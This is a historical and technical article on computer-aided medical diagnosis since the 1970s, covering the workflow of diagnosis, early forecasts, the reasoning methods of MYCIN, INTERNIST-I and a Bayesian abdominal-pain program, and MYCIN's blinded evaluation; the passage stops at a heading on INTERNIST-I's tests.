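# Computer-aided medical diagnosis since the 1970s and why it has not replaced physicians

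## The work of diagnosis and what it would mean to replace a physician

Computer-aided medical diagnosis is the use of software to help work out what illness a patient has. Physicians and engineers began building such software in the 1950s. Since the early 1970s, some programs have matched or beaten physicians at naming a disease from a written set of findings, which are the patient's symptoms, signs on examination and test results. But physicians still do most of the work of diagnosis. Naming the disease from findings already collected is only one part of that work, and the value of a program that does it well depends on the other parts.

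### The tasks of a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an American expert committee, gives one standard description of the work. The process begins when a patient notices a health problem and seeks care. The clinician then gathers information, interprets it and forms a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until the explanation is good enough to act on.

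Suppose a 31-year-old schoolteacher comes to an emergency department on a Sunday evening with a fever, a headache and a stiff neck. The physician first hears her complaint, which may be only that she feels terrible and cannot bear the light. The physician then takes a history by asking about the illness and her earlier health, starting with when the symptoms began. The World Health Organization's *Preparedness and response to bacterial meningitis outbreaks* (2026), a toolkit for front-line staff, advises clinicians to strongly suspect bacterial meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, when fever, a stiff neck and either headache or a clouded mind all come on within 48 hours. The physician also asks whether she has taken antibiotics left over at home, which could hide the bacteria from later tests, and whether she is pregnant or taking medicine that suppresses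 the immune system. Either would raise the risk of an infection with *Listeria*, which calls for an extra antibiotic. Her record lists a penicillin allergy, and when asked about it she describes a mild rash at the age of six. She volunteered none of these answers, but each is relevant to something the physician does later.

The physician then checks whether she can touch her chin to her chest, whether she has a rash that does not fade under pressure, and whether the optic disc at the back of the eye is swollen. Such a rash would suggest meningococcus, one of the bacteria that cause meningitis, and a swollen disc is a sign of raised pressure in the skull. According to WHO, only about half of adults with bacterial meningitis have the full classic set of signs, so a normal examination does not rule the disease out.

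The physician uses all this to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's findings. The schoolteacher's list might include bacterial meningitis, viral meningitis, bleeding around the brain, and influenza with aching neck muscles. The list would be different in a region with malaria or for a patient with advanced HIV.

The physician then chooses tests. The main one is a lumbar puncture, in which a needle in the lower back draws off some of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. In its meningitis guidelines, WHO (2025) calls for the puncture as soon as possible, preferably before antibiotics. But a patient who is barely conscious, has a swollen optic disc or has just had a first seizure needs a brain scan first, and where there is no scanner the puncture has to wait. The choice of test therefore depends on the examination, and its interpretation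 does too, in part. Bacterial meningitis typically gives fluid with many white cells, little glucose and much protein, and a particular kind of paired bacteria under the microscope points to meningococcus. None of these results alone can confirm or exclude meningitis, so WHO advises clinicians to read them together.

Treatment should begin before this sequence ends. The hospital should give the first antibiotic within an hour of admission, even if the puncture is delayed, so the physician may well order it on suspicion alone. The usual drug is ceftriaxone, a chemical relative of penicillin. The childhood rash is relevant here because WHO considers such drugs safe in most cases of non-severe penicillin allergy. According to the National Academies committee, clinicians need to reduce uncertainty only far enough to decide well. The patient's response to treatment then provides further evidence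 for the diagnosis.

Three tasks remain. The physician explains to the schoolteacher what the team suspects, how sure it is and why she needs a needle in her back. Somebody records the case for the night staff and for anyone who later asks what happened. Somebody also follows up over the next few days, when the laboratory may grow the bacterium and report which drugs kill it, and the physician adjusts the treatment. If it is meningococcus, her close contacts need preventive antibiotics, and deciding who counts as a schoolteacher's close contact may take some judgement.

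Researchers often test a doctor or a program on a vignette, a written case that stands in for a live patient. A vignette of the schoolteacher would give the time of onset, the pregnancy test, the harmless rash and the stiff neck in one paragraph. Its writer would already have listened to, questioned and examined the patient, and decided which facts to include.

### The programs

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from knowledge written down by or with human specialists. This knowledge, called the knowledge base, is stored separately from the code that applies it and can consist of rules, disease profiles or probabilities. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), a textbook chapter, describes rules as the typical form. A rule for the schoolteacher might be "If the spinal fluid contains paired bacteria of this kind, suspect meningococcus."

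Clinical decision support is a wider term that covers any software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, from a drug-interaction warning to a ranked list of diagnoses. A pop-up that warns against ceftriaxone because the schoolteacher's record mentions penicillin is decision support, though it does hardly any reasoning.

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can read a case and answer in ordinary language. It does not need medical rules written by hand or a patient's story translated into codes. Physicians can use it as decision support, but patients can also ask it questions from home without involving a clinician.

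In 1954 the British physician F. A. Nash described a diagnostic slide rule with cardboard strips for symptoms and signs. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) recounts how a team from Cornell, Mt. Sinai Hospital and IBM had adapted the idea to punch cards and then to a computer by the end of the decade. Researchers began working on automatic reading of heart tracings in 1957. Expert systems such as MYCIN and INTERNIST-I followed in the 1970s, and in 1977 a program called PUFF began interpreting breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. From the 1980s, decision support moved into hospital record systems. Neural networks, which learn from examples, became good at interpreting medical images in the 2010s. Researchers began testing language models on diagnostic cases in about 2023 and were still doing so in 2026.

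### The forecasts of 1959 and 1970

The computing researcher Robert Ledley and the radiologist Lee Lusted gave the field its first general theory at the end of the 1950s. They observed that physicians make a chain of complex decisions largely by intuition. According to Hasman (2022), in *My Journey Through the Field of Medical Informatics*, they proposed replacing intuition with logic to work out which diseases are compatible with the findings, probability to estimate how likely each of those diseases is, and value theory, now usually called decision analysis, to choose among treatments.

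The probability step uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

The left side is the probability of the disease given the finding, which is what the physician wants to know. The right side uses quantities that someone could in principle count in hospital records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 1,000 adults who come in with fever and headache have bacterial meningitis, and that the neck is stiff in 80% of those 5 but in only 2% of the other 995. Then 4 people with meningitis have a stiff neck, and so do about 20 people without it. A stiff neck therefore raises the probability of meningitis from 0.5% to 4 in 24, or about 17%. The physician then uses value theory to decide whether to treat. Untreated bacterial meningitis can kill within days, and an unnecessary dose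 of antibiotic usually does little harm, so the physician treats at 17%, even though most patients with a stiff neck do not have the disease.

Ledley and Lusted made modest claims for these methods. They expected the computer to make quantitative methods available to physicians and help them compare courses of action, but they conceded in *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (1959) that the methods still needed much testing under practical conditions. Others went further that year, including the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman, whose team at Cornell tested a diagnostic program on nearly 6,000 outpatients. He thought the interpretation of symptoms could be "so completely defined that it can be carried out by a machine".

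Computer diagnosis appealed partly because physicians were less reliable than their patients supposed. Hasman recalls his surprise at a study in which two experienced physicians, comparing a pair of chest X-rays to judge whether a disease had progressed, were likely to disagree in nearly a third of cases. A single reader was likely to contradict his own earlier judgement in about a fifth. But disagreement among experts also made it hard to know when the computer was right. Greene and Lea report that the early developers struggled to define a standard for measuring accuracy. By 1969 the Cornell blood-disease team conceded that machine learning could promise, at most, a program that matched the existing textbooks, even though their specialty was unusually well suited to a logical tree.

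The best-known forecast came a year later, from the physician William Schwartz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Schwartz wrote that the United States had too few physicians, that those it had were reluctant to practise in rural areas and poor city districts, and that medical knowledge was growing faster than any of them could retain it. Most people then expected computers to schedule admissions and keep records. He argued that this would make hospitals run better but that only using the computer as an intellectual tool could address these problems, and he thought the health-care system could be basically different by the year 2000. *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970) says in its abstract that computing would probably have its main influence by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions" of physicians. It also warns of psychological, organisational,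 legal, economic and technical drawbacks.

Warren Glaser, a professor of medicine, soon repeated Schwartz's suggestion without the words "augmenting" and "in some cases". He asked whether computing would "largely replace the intellectual functions" of physicians and answered "I think not", because nobody had reduced the exchange between patient and physician to mathematics, or soon would. The computer scientist Anthony Gorry, who worked with Schwartz, printed this objection in a funding proposal, *Computer Laboratory for Clinical Decision-Making* (1974), and treated it as a description of the work to be done. Gorry thought the main obstacle was the lack of a good theory of how expert clinicians think. Patients misreport or conceal symptoms, laboratories make mistakes, and diseases change over days. Experienced physicians cope with all of this in ways that no existing program could reproduce.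 Gorry's group therefore proposed to tape-record physicians reasoning aloud about cases and to build programs from the recordings.

Schwartz returned to the 1970 forecast at its halfway point. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) found that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians. They now described the forecast as a prediction of "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect" and did not mention replacement. They thought programs might still greatly assist physicians by 2000, but were unlikely to do so much sooner.

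### Three meanings of "replace"

Schwartz and Glaser disagreed so flatly partly because "replace" can mean at least three things. A machine may do one task that physicians used to do. It may settle a whole class of cases without a physician reviewing them (autonomous use). Or the health system may come to need fewer physicians. People easily confuse these meanings, as in a much-quoted 2016 forecast about radiologists, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

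Machines took over single tasks long ago. Greene and Lea remark that automated readings of heart tracings have become so ordinary that people no longer think of them as computer diagnosis. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an expert system called PEIRS interpreted 80 to 100 reports a day in a hospital's chemical pathology department, about a fifth of the department's output, with a diagnostic accuracy of about 95%. Researchers establish such results by giving the program and a specialist the same inputs and comparing their answers.

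A pathologist still had to check those reports. At 95% accuracy, four or five of the 80 to 100 reports produced each day would be wrong, and without a pathologist to correct them, they would go to the ward. Whether that would be acceptable depends on things the accuracy figure doesn't measure: how serious the errors are, whether the program can identify its doubtful answers, and what it does with a patient who doesn't belong in the class of cases it handles.

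Average accuracy can be badly misleading. Of the 1,000 adults with fever and headache described earlier, 5 have bacterial meningitis. A program that told all 1,000 they did not have it would be right 99.5% of the time, but it would send all five home. If a program puts meningitis at the top of the list for a vignette of the schoolteacher, that is useful evidence about its performance on one task, the differential diagnosis, but it does not show that a hospital could let the program deal with the next thousand people who arrive.

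The number of physicians also depends on how they spend their time and how many patients want to see them. If a task takes a tenth of a physician's day, a machine that does it perfectly frees at most a tenth of the day, minus the time the physician spends checking it. The freed time may go to longer conversations, as advocates in the 1960s hoped, or to patients who would otherwise have gone without care.

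The need for physicians could also fall without autonomous machines. Gorry expected a consulting program to let nurse practitioners in remote areas handle more serious problems than they otherwise could, and to tell them when to send a patient to a physician. A person would still review every case, but physicians would see fewer of them. However, Gorry and Schwartz were writing about places that could not get enough doctors, where a program could take over much of the medical work without putting any physician out of work.

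## How the early programs ranked possible causes

Much of the work on diagnostic programs in the 1970s went into differential diagnosis, which requires weighing one finding against another. Researchers at three universities did this in very different ways. MYCIN, built at Stanford, applied written rules to patients with serious infections. INTERNIST-I, built at the University of Pittsburgh, compared patients with stored profiles of diseases from across internal medicine. De Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain, built at Leeds, calculated probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

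### MYCIN's rules and questions

MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics, and to do that it had to work out which organisms were probably causing the infection. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes its knowledge as a collection of separate if-then rules. There were 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Victor Yu, who developed the rules on meningitis, wrote one that comes to this in plain English:

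> If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the stained smear of spinal fluid shows no organisms, the patient is more than ten days old and has had no neurosurgery, and the infection began in hospital, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and two other bacteria.

The numbers are certainty factors, MYCIN's measure of how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. The rule applies only when every condition holds.

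MYCIN used backward chaining, which means starting from the conclusion it needed and working back to the facts that could establish it, instead of asking the physician for every fact mentioned in its hundreds of rules. Its top rule was, in effect, that if some organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To check whether any organism needed treatment, the program searched for relevant rules and found one stating that organisms associated with significant disease need it. It then had to establish whether this organism was significant. Five rules dealt with that, and under one of them an organism is probably significant if it comes from a part of the body that is normally sterile. Applying that rule required knowing where the sample came from, and MYCIN asked the physician only after finding no rule that could work this out.

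When the program lacked a laboratory result, such as the name of an organism, it asked the physician first and used its rules only if the physician did not know. When it lacked a fact that even a physician must infer, such as whether an organism had merely contaminated the sample, it tried its rules first. If one condition of a rule failed, the program dropped the rule without checking the remaining conditions, so it could ask quite different questions about two patients.

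*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), explains why MYCIN used backward chaining. The builders wanted to avoid interpreting ordinary English, and they did not want to teach physicians a special input language. With backward chaining, physicians could usually answer the program's questions in one word. But physicians complained that the questions came in an unnatural order, so the builders added some fixed opening questions about each patient and each sample, and accepted that a few of the answers might go unused.

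The physician could also ask MYCIN to explain its reasoning. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis whom physicians at Stanford had treated without MYCIN's advice. Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY, and the program displayed Yu's rule, with the five conditions already established and the sixth, which depended on the answer. The user then typed HOW and the number of one condition to see how MYCIN had established that the infection was bacterial, and the program listed seven rules, with strengths from 0.19 to 0.98. The user typed HOW again to see how it had established that the patient was more than ten days old, and the program displayed the age the user had given, 34.

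A little later MYCIN asked whether the man had burns, and the user typed WHY twice. The program first displayed a rule linking serious burns to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, then the top rule about choosing a treatment. WHY moves up the chain of rules towards the program's goal, while HOW moves down towards the facts. Neither command goes beyond the rules, so a physician who wondered why an infection caught in hospital was more likely to be *E. coli* would have to look elsewhere, unless the rule's writer had attached a note or a reference, as some did. After 43 questions the program recommended ampicillin and gentamicin to cover four organisms.

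### Certainty factors

A certainty factor runs from -1, meaning the evidence has effectively disproved the conclusion, to 1, meaning the conclusion is definitely correct. A value of 0 means there is no evidence, or the evidence for and against the conclusion balances.

When MYCIN applied a rule, it reduced the rule's certainty factor to reflect any doubt about the conditions. Shortliffe gives the example of a bacterium that is certainly gram-negative (a staining result), fairly certainly rod-shaped (0.8) and more doubtfully aerobic (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest value, 0.6, as its confidence that all three conditions held. The rule had a factor of 0.8 for the conclusion that the bacterium belonged to the family that includes *E. coli*, so the conclusion received 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If confidence in a condition was 0.2 or less, the program treated the condition as unmet.

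Several rules could support the same conclusion. If the evidence so far gave X, a new rule gave Y, and both were positive, MYCIN combined them as

X + Y(1 - X)

New evidence for a cause closes part of the gap between the existing support and certainty, which is scored as 1. The fraction closed equals the strength of the new evidence. If the existing support is 0.6 and the new evidence has a strength of 0.5, the combined support is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 - 0.6) = 0.80. In the Stanford case, Yu's rule brought the support for *E. coli* to 0.74, and a second rule, which used the patient's white cell count, brought it to 0.93.

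When one value was positive and the other negative, later versions of MYCIN used

(X + Y) / (1 - the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

Contrary evidence of -0.3 therefore lowers 0.80 to (0.80 - 0.30) / (1 - 0.30) = 0.71. The original program subtracted the contrary evidence from the supporting evidence, which would have left 0.50. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the builders' review of the method, explains why they changed it. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring an organism to 0.999, and a single unfavourable rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2. One such rule could outweigh any number of favourable ones, and this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. The new formula, which the builders adopted in about 1977, leaves the same organism at about 0.99.

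Certainty factors look like probabilities, but they measure only how far the evidence has moved belief. The probability of meningitis in a patient with a stiff neck also depends on how common meningitis was among such patients to begin with. Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that leaving this out can rank two hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of organism A from 80% to 90%, and that of organism B from 20% to 80%. The evidence closes half the gap between A's initial probability and 100%, so A's factor is 0.5. It closes three quarters of the gap for B, so B's factor is 0.75, although B is still less likely than A.

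Adams also found that a substantial part of the method was ordinary probability theory plus the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent of one another. This assumption limits the numbers that experts can supply without contradicting themselves. If 1 patient in 11 has a disease and one finding supports it with a strength of 0.7, a second, independent finding can support it only with a strength below 0.04. Shortliffe and Buchanan had not noted this limit, and MYCIN's experts chose each number separately.

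The experts' numbers also mixed probability with consequences. Yu's rule about burns gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, which makes it dangerous to miss. Ledley and Lusted had wanted to calculate the probability of a disease first and weigh the consequences separately. A physician looking at a MYCIN number could not tell how much of it reflected likelihood and how much reflected caution.

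The builders accepted most of this criticism and defended the method on practical grounds. They said they wanted to build a program that made good decisions, not to describe how physicians think or ought to think. An expert had to supply only one number for each conclusion, whereas a sounder method would have needed two or more. Ignoring starting probabilities also did little harm when MYCIN was choosing among many organisms that were each unlikely at the outset. They conceded that this defense failed for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start with a probability of at least 50%.

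In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors in MYCIN's rules mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, seven cases gave the same organisms as before, and all ten gave the same treatment. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in just three. The exact numbers evidently mattered little for MYCIN's treatment advice. Its builders thought this was probably because one drug often works against many organisms, a reason that does not apply to a program whose job is to name a disease. They agreed that if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt the method. Shortliffe himself later recommended belief networks, which use probabilities to represent how facts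 bear on one another. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and David Heckerman concluded that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### INTERNIST-I's disease profiles

Jack Myers chaired the department of medicine at Pittsburgh until 1970 and came to think that internal medicine had become too large for anyone to remember. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls also being concerned that busy practitioners often knew the relevant facts but failed to consider the right diagnosis, particularly if the disease was unusual. He went through dozens of published cases with the computer scientist Harry Pople, explaining his reasoning at each step. Pople's first program included much of the anatomy and physiology that Myers had mentioned, but it was very slow and often got stuck in loops. They replaced it with a simpler program, and most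 of its structure dates from 1972.

The new program gave each disease a profile, a list of the findings that can occur with it. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the three ratings it used for findings. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding should make a physician suspect the disease as its cause. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The import, from 1 to 5, is how much the finding needs explaining, whatever the disease. Fever, for example, has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, because most patients with the disease have it. Its evoking strength for that disease is 0 because many other illnesses also cause fever.

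The program converted these ratings into points:

| Rating | Evoking strength: the patient has the finding and the disease explains it | Frequency: the disease usually causes the finding but the patient lacks it | Import: the patient has the finding and the disease does not explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | +4 | -1 | -2 |
| 2 | +10 | -4 | -6 |
| 3 | +20 | -7 | -10 |
| 4 | +40 | -15 | -20 |
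| 5 | +80 | -30 | -40 |

A patient might have fever, jaundice, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin and a recent history of drinking. For alcoholic hepatitis, these findings have evoking strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 2, which add 1 + 4 + 10 + 10 = 25 points. The program subtracts 15 points because the patient still has a good appetite, while most people with the disease lose theirs (frequency 4). It subtracts another 40 because the patient has a massively enlarged spleen, which has an import of 5 and is not in the disease's profile. Leaving age and sex aside, alcoholic hepatitis scores -30. A disease that explains the enlarged spleen avoids the 40-point penalty and may well rank higher.

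A list sorted by these scores would mix diseases of every organ. A patient can have both a heart disease and a brain disease, so strong evidence for one is no reason to reject the other. INTERNIST-I therefore compared the patient's findings that each disease left unexplained. If every finding unexplained by one disease was also unexplained by the other, the program treated the two as competing diagnoses. Otherwise, it allowed that the patient might have both.

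Suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver, a cough and rust-coloured sputum. Hepatitis explains only the jaundice and the enlarged liver. Suppose also that a blocked bile duct explains only the jaundice. Hepatitis then explains everything the blocked duct does, so the two are rivals. Pneumonia explains only the cough and the sputum. Hepatitis and pneumonia each explain findings that the other does not, so the patient may have both.

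INTERNIST-I compared the leading disease only with its rivals. It accepted the leader if it had no rivals or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in no other disease. If the lead was between 46 and 89 points, it asked about findings that would confirm the leading diagnosis. If two to four diseases were within 45 points of each other, it asked about findings that would separate them. If there were five or more, it asked about findings common in each, so that negative answers might eliminate some. It asked for history first, then examination findings, then laboratory results. If it ran out of questions before accepting a diagnosis, it displayed the remaining diseases in order without choosing one.

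Once it had accepted a diagnosis, the program set aside the findings that the disease could explain and started again on the rest. It gave bonus points to diseases linked with the one it had accepted, because physicians also prefer related diagnoses to a coincidence. Myers recalled that it once made eleven correct diagnoses in a single case. But the program could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it, and it too readily counted findings as explained. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, because the profile listed predisposing factors and effects together. Low potassium helps to bring on that disturbance, so it needed a separate explanation. The program also scored related findings twice. People with a raised level of one form of the pigment bilirubin in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine as well,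 yet each finding earned its own points, which favoured the most common explanation.

### Bayes' theorem and abdominal pain

De Dombal's program at Leeds, AAPhelp, was in use as early as 1971, according to the survey *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*. It used the probability step that Ledley and Lusted had proposed, applying Bayes' theorem to each diagnosis on a fixed list so that the probabilities added up to 100%.

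To use invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the patients who arrive with acute abdominal pain have appendicitis and that the other 70% have non-specific pain, which settles without treatment. In 75% of those with appendicitis, but only 20% of the others, the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen. For a patient whose pain has moved,

P(appendicitis | finding) = (0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.225 / 0.365 = 62%

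The 62% then becomes the starting probability for the next finding. If tenderness in the same place occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 30% of the others, finding it raises the probability of appendicitis to about 76%.

This second step assumes that the two findings occur independently among patients with the same diagnosis. If nearly everyone whose pain has moved also has the tenderness, whatever the diagnosis, the tenderness adds almost no information and the correct answer stays near 62%. A program that assumes independence will become overconfident as related findings accumulate, much as INTERNIST-I did with bilirubin. To avoid the assumption, its builders would need to count how often each combination of findings occurs. Twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million possible combinations, and no hospital has enough patients with appendicitis to cover them all.

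Adams wrote that even with the assumption, most realistic applications needed an unmanageable number of probabilities. A Bayesian version of INTERNIST-I, with 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, might need well over 1.5 million. Abdominal pain suited the Bayesian method better because it has fairly few common causes and surgeons often discover the true one.

Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, thought the method had the further advantage of making assumptions explicit. Physicians already consider how common a disease is and whether the findings fit it, but they do so intuitively and often with serious bias. With Bayes' theorem, a surgeon who doubts the 62% can check where the 30% came from, and may find that it came from another hospital. If only 10% of the surgeon's own patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, the same finding gives a probability of 29%.

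### Two diseases at once, and diseases not on the list

In the abdominal-pain example, the probabilities of appendicitis and non-specific pain must add up to 100%, so any evidence for one counts against the other. If the list also included kidney stones and a patient had both appendicitis and a stone, there would be good evidence for each, but the program would divide the probability between them. The builders could add "appendicitis with a kidney stone" as a separate diagnosis, but they would need to know how often each finding occurs in patients with both. For 500 diseases, there are 124,750 possible pairs. This limitation matters less in an emergency department, where most patients with sudden abdominal pain probably have one main cause, than on a general medical ward.

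Of these programs, INTERNIST-I made the most ambitious attempt to diagnose several diseases in one patient, a task that is hard even for physicians. As *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* observes, even a patient with a single disease usually has some findings that do not fit it, perhaps because of a mistaken account, an earlier illness or a false positive test. Deciding which findings belong together becomes harder with each additional disease. INTERNIST-I could work on only one group of competing diagnoses at a time, a limitation that Miller and his co-authors called "tunnel vision". If the program chose the wrong disease first, it attributed to that disease some of the findings that belonged to the next one.

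MYCIN largely avoided the difficulty because its purpose was treatment. It could record several infections in the same patient and several suspected organisms for each infection. In the Stanford case, it did not need to decide whether the man had one or two of the four organisms, because the drugs it recommended covered all four. The rules did treat the possible names of a single laboratory specimen as mutually exclusive, which is reasonable because one organism cannot belong to two species.

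None of the programs could name a disease that its builders had left out, but they failed in different ways. The Bayesian calculation can give a confident wrong answer. Suppose a woman with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy comes to a hospital whose program includes only appendicitis and non-specific pain. Her findings might occur in only 5% of patients with appendicitis and 0.5% of those with non-specific pain. The program would still report an 81% probability of appendicitis, because it only compares the listed diseases with each other. An extra category for "something else" would help, but somebody would have to estimate how often each finding occurs in it.

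INTERNIST-I had a similar weakness because it accepted a diagnosis based on its lead over rivals, regardless of its absolute score. A disease that explained the patient's findings poorly could be accepted if its rivals explained them even worse. However, the program kept the unexplained findings and continued until only unimportant ones remained, which gave an attentive physician some warning. Miller and his co-authors estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a patient with three major diseases, even the higher figure gives only a 42% chance that the knowledge base covers all three.

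The danger with MYCIN came partly from the fact that it covered only infections. If it found no significant infection, it reported that the patient did not need treatment. A patient with bleeding around the brain would still need treatment other than antibiotics.

### The cost of the knowledge base

The reasoning part of these programs was fairly simple, and INTERNIST-I's hardly changed after 1972. The knowledge base took much longer to build. Myers and his medical students worked on one disease at a time, reviewing the literature and consulting specialists. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis has about 75 entries, each with an evoking strength and a frequency, so it required about 150 judgements. The medical literature contained no figures for most of them. By 1982 the work had taken 15 person-years and produced just over 500 profiles, or about a week and a half of one person's work per disease,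 and at least a quarter of the major diagnoses were still missing.

The difficulty at Stanford was getting knowledge from the specialists. Physicians were not used to analyzing their own reasoning, and the builders found it "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew. Instead, they discussed difficult cases with the specialists and pressed them to justify each question and decision, collecting one small inference at a time. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives this piecemeal approach as perhaps the main reason for using rules. The team had first tried a network of linked concepts, but had trouble getting even a page or two of a textbook into it. Specialists could read a rule, object to it and see what happened when it changed. But the method depends on which cases are discussed, and a fact that doesn't come up in any of them may never enter the program.

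The certainty factors made MYCIN's rules depend on one another, although separate rules were meant to make the knowledge easy to extend by letting a writer add one without rereading the others. Suppose any one of three signs suggests an organism with a strength of 0.5. If a patient has all three signs, a single rule that joins them with "or" gives the organism 0.5, but three separate rules give it 0.875. MYCIN's format encouraged writers to split such a rule into three. The builders knew about this in the mid-1970s and did not change it, because it never caused a clear problem.

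*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* preserves a dispute from the team's electronic mail of February 1976 that shows how much work could go into the numbers. Yu's meningitis rules drew on many weak clues, and he gave them factors such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which were too small to count alone but could together exceed the 0.2 threshold. He adjusted the numbers until the scale worked. After that, if the program got a case wrong, he looked for missing information and left the numbers alone. Clancey objected that nobody could weigh a clue without knowing which others would appear with it, and that some combinations would make no medical sense. Jan Aikins, a teammate, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming Yu's system. She also passed on a Stanford infectious disease professor's warning that even if the specialists there agreed on the numbers, those on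 the East Coast probably would not.

Clancey and Cooper's experiment three years later suggests that the precise values mattered less than the team had feared, at least for treatment. The experiment did not test what happens when someone outside the team adds a rule.

A Bayesian program replaces many of these arguments with counting, but somebody has to record the same findings in the same way for a large number of patients and then establish what each patient really had. A new test cannot enter the calculation until enough patients with each disease have had it. Adams notes that when data were lacking, some researchers asked experienced physicians to estimate the probabilities, so the programs again depended on the expert judgement that counting was meant to replace.

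The builders could also never declare a knowledge base finished. Myers found omissions particularly troublesome. If a disease's profile left out a finding, INTERNIST-I assumed that the finding never occurs in that disease, so the correct diagnosis lost points when a patient had it. The team discovered many such gaps only by running case after case. Medicine also kept changing. Myers describes a link from AIDS to a form of pneumonia, which nobody could have entered in the 1970s because physicians did not recognise AIDS until 1981. Adding a new disease means writing its profile and finding every older profile that should now refer to it.

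## How the early programs did when tested

Medical programs are hard to test because the right answer is often in dispute. When the Stanford team first tested MYCIN on patients with bacteria in the blood, the specialists who judged its advice disagreed about the best treatment. They also knew the advice came from a computer, so their opinion of computers may have affected their ratings.

### MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis

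Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, hiding the source of each prescription. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten hard-to-diagnose patients with infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and two bacterial cases. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed from the same written summaries, which stopped where treatment began. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the county hospital's doctors had given.

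Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the prescriptions. For each case, they each wrote their own prescription and then rated the ten others as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer. In the table, "acceptable" includes the first two ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges found the treatment acceptable, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
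|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%, average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| County hospital's doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, but was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. Much of its shortfall came from disagreement among the judges. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges wanted chloramphenicol as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so MYCIN lost half the available marks for that case. The same judges rejected 44.5% of the prescriptions written by the Stanford faculty, three of whom were qualified to be judges. The cases were open to disagreement because the stained smear of spinal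 fluid showed no organisms in six of the ten.

The last column of the table shows whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. This is a more objective standard, but a prescriber can do well on it by giving every patient several drugs. The county hospital's doctors missed no organisms, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's choices also missed no organisms and included fewer drugs.

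Ten cases are too few to establish that a program is safe. A prescriber who misses a treatable organism in one case out of ten, on average, still has about a 35% chance of getting through ten cases without a miss. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the number was small. They chose it because each judge had to rate 100 prescriptions, and they said that several hundred other cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence. More cases of the same kind would not have removed the study's other limits. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient whose headache and fever had some other cause. The judges rated only the choice of drugs, which could be right even if the diagnosis was wrong. Because MYCIN worked from the summaries, the study also did not test how it would do if a tired physician overlooked a rash.

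### INTERNIST-I on nineteen published cases

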